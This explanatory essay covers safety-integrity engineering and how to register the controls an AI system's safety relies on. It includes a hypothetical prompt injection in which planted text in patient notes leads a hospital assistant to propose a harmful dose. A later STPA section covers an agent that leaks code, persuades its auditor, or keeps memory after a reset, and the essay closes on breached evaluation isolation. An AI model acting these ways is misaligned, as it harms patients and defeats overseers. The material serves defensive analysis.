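If the plant has records of how a control has performed, the scores should come from those. Otherwise, the NRC's tables give suggested ranges by type of control. A person who must respond to a rare, unplanned event scores −1 or −2 on the PFD table. A single automatic device scores −2 or −3, and so does a person who carries out a routine, planned task. A passive device, such as a narrow tank that works by its shape, can score −3 or −4. An analyst who lacks details about a control should use the least favourable score in the range.

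The annex then limits how much credit a plant may take. To use a score below −1, the plant has to show that it has high-quality management measures, because people can undo even a very reliable control. For example, a narrow pipe will not widen on its own, but a maintenance team with poor control of design changes might replace it with a wider one.

Evidence can rarely justify a score of −4 or −5, because most types of single control have failed somewhere. On the table for yearly frequencies, a score of −4 requires hundreds of similar controls in the industry with no failures in 30 years. That is thousands of years of combined operation, and few plants could assemble such a record for equipment that closely matches their own. The monitor that needed −5 would therefore probably fail review, and the plant would have to add another control or make fewer transfers.

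More inspections can't raise a control's reliability indefinitely either. NRC's *Qualitative Criteria for Evaluation of Likelihood*, draft guidance from 2005, rejects the idea that ever stricter management measures, such as inspections, can achieve any reliability a plant wants. It advises plants to design each control with the reliability it needs and then use management measures to preserve that reliability.

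### Safety integrity levels

Makers of safety equipment usually express targets as safety integrity levels (SILs), four bands defined in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by the 61508 Association, a British group of users and suppliers, gives the bands for controls that act rarely. The instrument maker PR electronics lists both these and the hourly bands for controls that act often or continuously.

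| Level | PFD, averaged over time | Factor by which the control reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The level applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. The imaginary tank needs a shut-off with a PFD of 0.0009, which is SIL 3, whereas either initiating event alone would have required only SIL 2. SIL 3 costs the site more because a higher level also requires more rigour in how engineers develop and operate the equipment.

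The PFD and hourly columns give similar failure rates at about one demand a year, the boundary between the modes. A control with a PFD of 0.01 that faces one demand a year fails 0.01 times a year on average, and 10⁻⁶ failures an hour is about 0.009 failures a year. The gap grows quickly as demands become more frequent. At one demand a day, a PFD of 0.01 means three or four failures a year, about 400 times the hourly limit for the same level.

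In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) makes the same conversion for a system that classifies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once in a thousand hours, the loosest numerical level he lists for aviation software, the system would have to be right 99.999997% of the time.

### How often to test

For an idle control, the PFD depends heavily on the interval between tests. Suppose that a valve develops dangerous hidden faults at a rate λ and that workers test it at regular intervals of length *T*. A fault may appear at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before someone finds it. The valve is therefore out of action for a fraction of the time equal to the rate of faults multiplied by their average duration:

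PFD ≈ λ × *T* / 2

The approximation works when λ*T* is small and repairs are quick compared with the test interval. In NRC's example, a weekly test leaves a fault undiscovered for 3.5 days on average, or about 0.01 of a year.

The 61508 Association uses a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous hidden faults per hour for a shut-off valve with its actuator and solenoid. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests the PFD is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.009, which barely meets SIL 2. Testing every six months halves the PFD to 0.0046, while testing every two years doubles it to 0.018, which meets only SIL 1.

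Workers would have to test this valve about every five weeks to bring its PFD down to the tank's target of 0.0009, and that would leave no allowance for faults in the level switch or the logic. A site would more likely fit a second valve, but the two valves would share some causes of failure, so the site could not simply multiply their PFDs.

The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault and leaves the valve working. The Buncefield tests did not leave the switch working, and tests can also miss faults. In the Association's example, workers time the valve as it closes and inspect it visually, but they do not test for internal leaks, which account for 15% of its failures. The analyst therefore claims that the test finds the remaining 85%. This figure is generous because it includes the 18% of failures classed as "other", which the analyst only assumes an inspection would reveal.

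The missed faults accumulate until someone replaces or fully overhauls the valve. Suppose that happens every ten years. With yearly tests, the 85% of faults that the test can find contribute 0.85 × 0.009, or about 0.008. The other 15% contribute 0.15 × 0.092, or about 0.014, because each lasts five years on average. The total of about 0.022 drops the valve to SIL 1. Since the faults that the test misses contribute more than the rest, the site would gain more from adding a leak test than from repeating the existing test more often.

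The Association finds a similar effect in a larger system with three pressure sensors and two valves. The system reduces risk by a factor of 717 if tests are perfect, but by a factor of 295 with realistic allowances for imperfect tests.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

This arithmetic may make guesses look more reliable than they are. After Buncefield, HSE's laboratory examined a sample of the LOPA studies that fuel sites had submitted, seven of them in detail, and found that most used some data that were inappropriate or highly uncertain. Human error dominated several of the estimates. Some studies split an initiating event into parts, gave each part its own error probability and multiplied the probabilities as if they were independent. If a worker must make three checks and has a one in ten chance of missing each, multiplication gives a one in a thousand chance of missing all three.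 But a tired worker who misses the first check is more likely to miss the others, so the true chance is higher. Only one of the studies tested how much its answer would change if an assumption was wrong.

The usual reply is that the numbers are order-of-magnitude guides and should not be read more finely. The NRC annex does not treat its own thresholds of −4 and −5 as strict limits. The NRC also tells reviewers not to rely on the scores alone, and lets them weigh matters such as the independence of the controls. For the pressure system, the figure dropped from 717 to 295, but both values are within SIL 2. Rough numbers can also support sound decisions. Most of the consultants behind the fuel-site studies recommended high-integrity overfill protection, and HSE's reviewers thought this was a good position, given the weaknesses they had found.

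This reply is convincing when the errors are modest and some are too optimistic while others are too pessimistic. But an analyst under pressure to show that a plant is safe may make every estimate too optimistic, and three inputs that are each too optimistic by a factor of three make the result too optimistic by a factor of 27. The bands can also turn a small difference into a large one, since a shut-off with a target failure probability of 0.0011 is SIL 2 and one with a target of 0.0009 is SIL 3.

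Varying the assumptions shows which of them matter. If staff in the example choose the wrong tank twice as often, the shut-off needs a PFD of 0.0007, and if the calculation gives the alarm no credit, it needs 0.0003. Both are still SIL 3. But if the gauge sticks once in 20 years instead of once in 11, the target relaxes to 0.0013, which is SIL 2. If it sticks three times a year, the target tightens to 0.00003, which is SIL 4. That last case is plausible after Buncefield, and the sensible response would be to repair the gauge. The site should therefore put most of its effort into finding out how often its own gauge sticks.

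Software poses a harder problem than rough data because the formula λ*T*/2 describes parts that break at random. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day, and repeating a test that missed it will miss it again. As Lohn notes, the American military standard MIL-STD-882E states that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine and cannot be based on historical data. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, similarly holds that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified in the way used for random hardware failures. Lohn nevertheless thinks AI designers need failure rates as a "rough guidepost" to the reliability that critical systems require. The accident-frequency equation can provide that, because it uses the demands on a control and the harm it must prevent to calculate the required reliability, whatever the control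 is made of. Showing that software meets the requirement takes separate evidence.

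## How much reliability can be shown for conventional software?

Suppose a small computer controls the tank's automatic shut-off. It reads the level switch and signals the valve to close. The site's operator wants to claim that the program fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. A program does not corrode, stick or wear out, so engineers cannot start from a failure rate as they do for the valve.

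### Failures without wear

A program fails because of a fault in its design, such as a coding error or a situation nobody thought of. Engineers call this a systematic failure, because the same conditions will produce it every time and in every copy. A second computer running the same program gives no protection against it, since both will fail together.

Such a program can be given a failure probability. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either correct or incorrect, but its surroundings feed it inputs at random, so its failures also come at random. Suppose the shut-off's computer checks its memory every hour, on the hour, and a coding mistake makes it miss any signal that arrives during the 3.6 seconds this takes. If demands come at random times, one in a thousand will fall in that gap, and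 the PFD is 0.001. If deliveries are scheduled so that tanks tend to fill close to the hour, the PFD could be far higher with the same code.

A program's failure probability therefore depends on the inputs it receives as well as on its code. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after software reused from Ariane 4 was exposed to launch conditions its designers had not planned for. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a study for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) cite this case as a warning about inputs that engineers wrongly believe to be impossible.

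They also explain why a few severe tests prove less for software than for a structure. If a bridge survives a load of 10 tonnes, it will usually survive 9. But a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that is almost identical. Small changes to the code can also have large effects. An American telephone company once made a change to its switching software that it thought was too small to need testing. The change contained a fault that brought down long-distance calling along the eastern seaboard for several hours.

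### Counting failure-free tests

One way to measure a program's PFD is to run it through many simulated demands. The tank's shut-off faces a real demand only about once in nine years, so a few thousand real demands would take tens of thousands of years.

If the PFD is *p*, the program handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program with a PFD of 0.001 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, so 1,000 clean tests are weak evidence that it is any better than that. The tester needs enough tests to make such luck improbable. For a confidence level *C*, the chance of a lucky pass should be no more than 1 − *C*:

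(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

The result is rounded up to a whole number. The last column below uses about five minutes per test, the average that Littlewood and colleagues report for the test equipment at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

| PFD to show | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence | Running time at 99% |
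|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 38 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 160 days |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 4.4 years |

A confidence of 99% means that a program with a PFD at or above the target would fail at least once in 99% or more of such test runs. It does not mean that the PFD has a 99% chance of being below the target. The confidence level matters when comparing two entries in a register. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), asks for about 46,000 clean tests to support a PFD of 0.0001 at high confidence. If the figure is only a best estimate for a risk model, it accepts about 7,000 tests, which corresponds to 50% confidence.

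The formula also depends on four assumptions about the tests. One is that the tests are independent, so that one result cannot affect the next. ONR therefore wants every test to start with the system in the same state. Restarting the computer before each test would achieve this, but the tests would then miss a fault that builds up over months of running.

The mix of test inputs must match real use. Suppose 1% of real demands come while two pumps are running, and the program always fails then. If the testers never simulate that condition, the program could pass all 4,603 tests even though its true PFD is at least 0.01. The right mix is even harder to establish for a trained model that answers questions from the public.

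The testers must also recognise every failure. If their checks miss half the failures at random, 4,603 clean tests support only a PFD of about 0.002.

Finally, the code must stay the same. If test 4,000 reveals a fault and a programmer fixes it, the earlier tests were of a different program. The fix may also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and colleagues think the only safe course is often to assess the changed program from the beginning.

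### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 examined what would happen if engineers used such tests to show the reliability expected of airliners, usually fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure from just one of its critical systems.

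Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor should expect after a clean test. If the assessor starts with no relevant knowledge and sees *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of another *t* hours without failure is

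*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has a one in two chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about a one in a thousand chance of running another million. An assessor would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

Engineers can try to reach a reliability target sooner by fixing faults as they find them and projecting the improvement forward, but the gains shrink because the frequent faults are found early and the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system in which the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years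 of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one experimental program and calculated that it would need 23 fixes to reach the airliner target, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by vote. But the versions can fail together, because some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

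These results are less discouraging for controls that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to the airliner target would take about 1.3 years if a system received one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. They doubt that many real-time systems could be tested so quickly, and a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second. Still, a determined test team could show that a shut-off meets a required PFD of 0.001.

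### Counting what assessors already know

Assessors usually know something about a program before they test it, such as how engineers designed it and what reviewers found. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor estimates the probability that the program has no dangerous faults. For the remaining probability, the assessor assumes whatever failure rate would make the prediction most pessimistic.

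For example, suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a program has no dangerous faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without failing. Let *s* be the chance that a faulty version would have survived those *n* hours. It would survive 11*n* hours with probability *s*¹¹, so the chance that the program runs for another 10*n* hours without failing is

(0.95 + 0.05 × *s*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05 × *s*)

This has a minimum of about 0.96, when *s* is about 0.78. An assessor with no earlier evidence would put the chance at only 1 in 11. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the gain as roughly tenfold, meaning that after *n* clean hours, the assessor can expect about 10*n* more.

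They add a second step, called bootstrapping. If only a few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, the assessor might initially need confidence in 100,000 safe hours rather than a billion. That would take 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's experience then supports the second year's larger fleet, and so on. This makes the amount of testing feasible, although the early passengers accept some of the remaining uncertainty, and a major software update would weaken the evidence from earlier flights.

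Most of the difficulty with this method is in establishing the starting confidence. The assessor in the example would have predicted at least a 95% chance of success before running any tests, so the tests added only about one percentage point. With a starting confidence of 50%, the prediction falls to about 60%.

A figure of 95% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects. If the assessor had no view of the method beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 95% would take 18 successes in a row, each on a comparable program already known to have met its target. In 1993 they expected that combining a good development record with failure-free tests would help, but not dramatically. A tenfold gain is valuable for a PFD of 0.001, but getting from 1,000 hours of testing to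 a billion requires a millionfold gain.

### Asking for rigour when nobody can measure

Safety standards address this problem largely by specifying how carefully engineers must work. DO-178C, the aviation standard, assigns software a development-assurance level according to the worst effect its failure could have. Higher levels require more checks, tests that exercise the code more thoroughly, and more independence between the people who write the software and those who verify it.

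| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition must be shown to affect the decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | No set coverage of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | The standard sets no requirements |

Suppose a line of code closes the valve if the level is high *and* the switch is healthy. One test that closes the valve is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the valve stays open. Level A needs three tests, one with both conditions true and one for each condition being false while the other is true. The extra test could reveal that the program ignores the switch's health, but it doesn't measure how often that would matter in service.

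The standard does not assign failure probabilities to its levels. According to a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote from earlier versions, this is because no known method of estimating them was trustworthy enough.

IEC 61508 ties its recommended development methods to its numerical safety integrity levels (SILs). It highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4. However, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, another part of the standard recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

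Littlewood and colleagues doubt that following the methods for a level justifies claiming its number. They accept that engineers should look harder for faults in more critical software, but nobody can say how much a given method reduces the failure rate, because that depends on which faults it removes and how often real inputs would have triggered them.

The best argument on the other side is the operating record, which is good evidence that careful development can work. Airliner software has run for years in hundreds of aircraft without failure. Canada's CANDU reactors, which adopted computers for shutdown decisions in the early 1980s, had a reported 288 computer-years of operation by 1991. Every computer failure in that time was in the safe direction, compared with about three-quarters of failures in the conventional parts of the system. But these records became available only after the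 systems were running, and a regulator has to decide beforehand about a new program that may differ in important ways.

ONR takes a middle position. It connects development methods to numbers, but limits the numbers a plant can claim.

| Importance of the system | Development methods ONR initially expects | PFD usually accepted at first | Best PFD with further justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
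| Class 2 | SIL 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Class 3 | SIL 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The SIL 4 band extends to 0.00001, but ONR accepts no figure lower than 0.0001 for any single computer-based safety system. The plant must show that the developers worked to a high standard, and a separate team must examine the finished product. If that team finds many faults, the plant must fix them, re-examine the development process for similar mistakes, and repeat enough of the independent checks. This seems a sensible use of the fault count, because an unexpectedly high count suggests that more faults remain undiscovered.

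### The protection system at Sizewell B

British regulators had to settle these questions for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which started up in 1995. Its primary protection system uses computers to detect dangerous conditions and shut the reactor down. The system's four channels protect it against hardware failures, but all four run identical software.

The plant's safety case required a PFD of 0.001 from this system. In 1991 the nuclear inspectorate judged that software could support a claim approaching 0.0001 if it passed a demanding special procedure, but that available techniques could not justify a claim of 0.00001. The requirement was therefore about ten times less strict than the best claim the inspectorate thought software could support. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament that year that the inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until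 Nuclear Electric, the plant's owner, made an acceptable safety case.

The owner also built a secondary protection system from hard-wired circuits, with a required PFD of 0.0001. Hansard (1989) records that the computers would protect against all faults and the simpler system against the "less unlikely" ones. To see why this makes sense, suppose one kind of fault happens once a year and another once in 10,000 years. If the two systems fail independently, the frequent fault gets past both 1 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁷ times a year. The rare fault gets past the computers alone 0.0001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁷ times a year. Both rates would be ten times higher if the software's PFD were really 0.01 rather than 0.001.

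The two systems used different technology, which made their independence easier to defend, though they could still share causes of failure. Daly and Orme (1992) report in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* that the reliability claimed for each system was limited by the allowance for failures that affect several channels at once, not by random breakdowns.

Nuclear Electric checked the primary software with an effort comparable to the developer's. The work included static analysis, which examines code without running it. Part of the work became separate evidence in the safety case. The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the development process, the analysis and the tests together supported a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001.

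Other experts wanted tests on randomly chosen demands that matched real operation, so that the formula for failure-free tests would apply. They wanted more confidence in the same PFD, not a better PFD. Littlewood and colleagues found no objective principle for deciding whether the safety case needed this extra confidence. At five minutes each, 4,603 tests would have taken 16 days of running time, which seems modest for a nuclear power station. It would have been harder to establish a realistic mix of reactor faults and to judge every result correctly.

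ONR now highly recommends statistical testing. Its guidance accepts that better software engineering may one day support a PFD below 0.0001, but the limit is still the one British regulators used in the early 1990s. Where the most important safety functions need two different protection systems and one uses a computer, ONR expects the other to work without a computer.

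## Which parts of an AI system does safety depend on?

The engineers at Sizewell B argued about how reliable the reactor's protection system was, but nobody doubted that safety depended on it. It can be harder to tell which parts of an AI system safety depends on. A company may train its model to refuse some requests, put filters around it, restrict the tools it can use and ask people to review its work, without deciding which of these safeguards its safety argument needs. Until someone decides, the company can't know which safeguards to set reliability targets for.

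### The removal test

An analyst can find the relied-on controls by naming the unacceptable outcome and tracing the accident sequences that lead to it. For each sequence, they remove one control at a time on paper and check whether the safety argument still holds. If it doesn't, the control goes on the register. The American rule for fuel plants uses the same test to decide whether a control is "necessary", but no such rule covers AI systems.

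Removing a control also means removing anything that works only because of it. If two filters can each do the same job, the safety argument still holds when only one is removed, so an analyst who puts each filter back before removing the other will list neither. The analyst can avoid this by leaving a control out once the argument has held without it, then testing the rest. The order of removal then determines which filter is listed, so the company is in effect choosing which one to rely on.

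Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant that reads patients' notes and drafts changes to their prescriptions. The unacceptable outcome is that a patient receives a dangerous dose because of a draft, and the hospital tolerates this at most once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. (All the figures are invented.) The assistant writes 200 drafts a day, or 73,000 a year, and one in a thousand contains a dangerous dose. An output filter, here an ordinary program, compares each dose with the maximum for that drug and misses 1% of the dangerous ones. A pharmacist then reviews every remaining draft and misses one dangerous draft in ten. If the two controls fail independently, the frequency of harm is

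73,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.073 a year

or once in about 14 years. Without the pharmacist it would be 0.73 a year, and without the filter 7.3, so both go on the register. So does the permission setting that lets the assistant write drafts but not active prescriptions. The setting catches no errors itself, but without it the assistant could bypass the pharmacist.

The calculation also depends on the model, because it assumes that only one in a thousand of the model's drafts is dangerous. If the hospital cannot support that figure, it has to use a higher rate.

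Suppose that once a year an update to the model makes dangerous drafts a hundred times more common. About 20 dangerous drafts a day then reach the filter, and 0.02 a day reach a patient. If the fault lasts a week, it adds 0.14 to the yearly figure, which then exceeds the limit. If staff notice the fault and restore the previous version within a day, it adds only 0.02, and the total of 0.093 is just within the limit. Monitoring and rollback therefore go on the register as a single control, since neither helps here without the other, and together they must end the fault within about 32 hours. If the previous version has the same fault, only shutting the assistant down will end the problem.

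Someone might also use prompt injection, planting text in a patient's notes that tells the assistant to propose a harmful dose. The attacker could choose a dose below the drug's general maximum that is still dangerous for a patient with weak kidneys, so the dose filter can't be counted as protection against this attack. If ten such texts arrived in a year, the pharmacist would miss one. Only 0.007 of the yearly limit is left, so an input filter and the model's trained refusal to obey planted instructions would need a combined PFD of 0.007. The hospital might find it easier to keep outside documents away from the assistant.

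Cutting the assistant off from the internet has no effect on the planted text already in the notes or on the other two sequences. But if the unacceptable outcome were a leak of patients' records, network isolation might be the most important control, so the analyst has to repeat the test for each outcome.

| Control | It belongs on the register if the argument assumes that... | A dependency that is easy to miss |
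|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model itself declines harmful requests | The exact model version and its standing instructions |
| Input filter | Harmful or planted text does not reach the model | Every route by which text arrives, including files and web pages |
| Output filter | Harmful answers or actions stop before they take effect | The filter sees the final output, after any later changes |
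| Tool permissions | The system cannot take certain actions | Other accounts or passwords within its reach |
| Network isolation | The system cannot reach outside computers | Shared services that have their own connections |
| Human review | A person catches what the software misses | Enough time, knowledge and freedom to refuse |
| Monitoring | Someone learns of a fault within a stated time | The activities that the monitor covers |
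| Shutdown and rollback | Staff can end a fault within a stated time | Authority to stop, and a safe version to restore |

### Three ways to argue that an AI system is safe

The hospital's argument rests mostly on what surrounds the model. The safety consultancy Adelard expects most arguments to take this form in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator. It thinks anyone is very unlikely to build enough confidence in an AI component alone, because developers rarely specify its behaviour fully and nobody can derive all the ways it might fail. Adelard sets out three claims that a company could make instead, and expects arguments for real systems to combine them.

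| Claim | Example | What goes on the register |
|---|---|---|
| The system can tolerate the AI's failure | An AI adjusts a valve that physically cannot open too far | The physical limit on the valve |
| Other components prevent the hazard | An AI drafts prescriptions that a program and a pharmacist check | The program, the pharmacist and the setting that makes review compulsory |
| The AI's benefits outweigh its risks | A robot enters a radioactive area in place of a worker | The robot's performance and the procedure for recovering it after a breakdown |

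A claim of tolerance sometimes needs no register. For example, an AI that sorts old maintenance records may have no way to cause an accident, though Adelard warns that an operator may act on its reports, which would create one. If the claim depends on a limit, the company must show that every output within the limit, and every combination of those outputs, is safe. That may be possible for a single valve, but Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could identify all the possible actions of an agent that makes its own plans across several systems.

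In Britain, operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so showing that the system tolerates the AI's errors is only part of the argument. Adelard explains this by pointing out that a random number generator connected to the same valve would be just as safe. The company must also show that the AI is preferable to a conventional component.

If a safety argument relies on the AI's benefits, the AI itself belongs on the register, because the argument fails if the benefits do not appear. If the robot often breaks down and workers must go in to fetch it, they may receive more radiation than if they had done the job themselves. Adelard gives another example in which several small autonomous vehicles replace one large vehicle with a driver. Each crash does less damage, but the small vehicles may all crash if they share a fault, so their independence belongs on the register too.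 A claim about benefits also seems the easiest to exaggerate, since the organisation that wants to use the AI will usually estimate both the benefits and the risks.

### What monitors can and cannot detect

When other components have to prevent the hazard, some will usually be monitors. Adelard describes three types of monitor, which differ in what they observe.

Environment monitors check that a system is working in the conditions its developers designed it for. A program can easily check that a temperature is within range, but it is much harder to write a rule for whether a photograph is lit well enough for an AI to recognise the objects in it. Developers can train a detector to spot unfamiliar inputs, but the detector then depends on its training data just as the AI does, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors at present. It suggests a site could change the surroundings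 instead, for example by installing lamps and checking that the light stays bright enough. The lamps and the light meter would then be relied-on controls.

A health monitor checks the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty, often using a confidence value. The monitor is almost always part of the AI or dependent on its outputs, so it may be wrong for the same reasons as the AI. Adelard warns against treating a confidence value as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation. A model's reported confidence of 99% therefore does not justify entering a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 in the register.

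Behaviour monitors compare the AI's outputs or actions with limits that engineers know to be safe. Examples are the hospital's dose filter and a boundary that an autonomous vehicle may not cross. These monitors are the easiest type to put on a register because they can be ordinary software with a written specification. Choosing the limits is difficult because tight limits make the AI much less useful and loose ones let unsafe outputs through. When many variables are involved, nobody may know exactly where the safe region ends.

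Monitoring outputs works much better when an answer is easier to check than to find. If engineers can simulate every design an AI proposes, the AI can produce bad designs most of the time and still be worth using.

A monitor also needs a recovery plan, just as the tank's alarm needed an operator and a valve. If a conventional system could take over from the AI, the company would probably have used it from the start, so a person usually has to take over. Adelard expects that person to be able, in a sense, to do the task without the AI. It also notes that operators may start to ignore a system that raises many false alarms. The register entry should therefore cover the whole response, including a time limit and evidence that the person can meet it.

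### Accidents in which nothing fails

The removal test is meant to find controls whose absence would allow harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that focusing on failing parts misses many accidents in complex systems, because they arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software interpreted as touchdown, and it shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Leveson says the legs and the software both met their own requirements.

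Something similar could happen at the hospital if a patient has two conditions that call for the same drug and the assistant writes a separate draft for each. Both doses are below the maximum, so the filter passes them. Two pharmacists each approve one sensible-looking prescription, and the patient receives a dangerous total dose. No control has failed, and the calculation of 0.073 harmful doses a year doesn't include this kind of accident.

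Leveson's method for finding such cases is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which she and John Thomas explain in a 2018 handbook. It has four stages:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part and what information comes back.
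3. For each command, ask whether it could cause a hazard if nobody gives it, if someone gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out why each of these unsafe commands might occur, including mistaken beliefs about the state of the system.

At the hospital, one command is the pharmacist's approval. An analyst who asks when giving approval could be unsafe would find the case where another draft for the same drug is waiting. The diagram would show that the pharmacist gets no information about that other draft.

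In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues. The sketch concerns an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak secret code. A weaker but trusted model and a human auditor check the agent's work, and supporting software clears its memory between tasks. Mylius began with six possible losses and 18 hazards, focused on one loss and one hazard, and chose four unsafe commands to examine in detail.

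Several of the identified causes were outside the software. The team might detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because the company wants the research finished. The auditor might approve harmful work because the agent persuaded them it was safe. A bug might cause a memory reset to leave information behind, with no check to confirm that the reset worked.

These findings are useful, but the paper does not show how much better STPA is than the alternatives, because Mylius did not have another team analyse the same system with a different method. He accepts that other systematic methods might produce similar results. Korbak and colleagues also did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that had contributed to past problems. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably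 have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is Google's own estimate and concerns the reliability of its services.

To use the results in a register, the analyst turns each unsafe interaction into a constraint and then asks what will enforce it. The table gives illustrative constraints and entries for three of Mylius's scenarios and for the hospital's double prescription.

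| Unsafe interaction | Constraint | Change to the register |
|---|---|---|
| Managers delay a shutdown to finish research | The engineer on duty can stop the system without approval | Add the engineer's authority, a time limit and unannounced drills to the shutdown entry |
| A reset leaves information in the agent's memory | No task starts until a separate check confirms the reset | Add the check as a new control, with its own test |
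| The agent persuades the auditor | A reviewer who has not seen the agent's arguments must also agree | Add the second review and the rule that keeps the reviewer apart from the agent |
| Two acceptable drafts add up to a dangerous dose | No draft takes effect until a program has checked the patient's total dose | Rewrite the function of the dose filter |

A defender of the removal test could reply that these interactions are accident sequences the analyst missed. This seems right for the double prescription. Once the hospital knows about it, it can estimate how often such pairs occur and set a reliability target for the new check. It would need that estimate even if it used STPA, which doesn't provide frequencies. The reply works less well for the delayed shutdown, because nobody has a good way to measure the chance that a company will hesitate when stopping is expensive. The register can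 still record who has the authority to stop the system, and drills can show whether they use it.

### The EU's "safety component"

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "safety component" as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. These two criteria resemble the purpose and failure tests for offshore equipment. The Act uses the term mainly to decide which AI systems count as high-risk, such as some that help run machinery or the electricity supply. The definition does not itself require anyone to list the controls on an AI system.

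The Act's definition also leaves out much of what a register would include. The hospital's dose filter would probably qualify, but the pharmacist would not, because a person is not a component and the Act deals with human oversight separately. The definition includes no reliability target or test of whether a safety argument relies on the part. A control that only prevents leaks of private records might fall outside it, since a leak need not endanger anyone's health or property. According to an introductory passage about critical infrastructure, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify either. That might exclude network isolation, which can look like a pure cybersecurity measure, even though two AI companies discovered in 2026 how much the safety of their own tests depended on it.

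### Isolation that did not hold

When AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems, they switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. They run these tests in an environment that is supposed to have no path to the outside world. Because those safeguards are off and the model's behaviour is uncertain, the argument that the tests are safe depends mostly on this isolation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the practice as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

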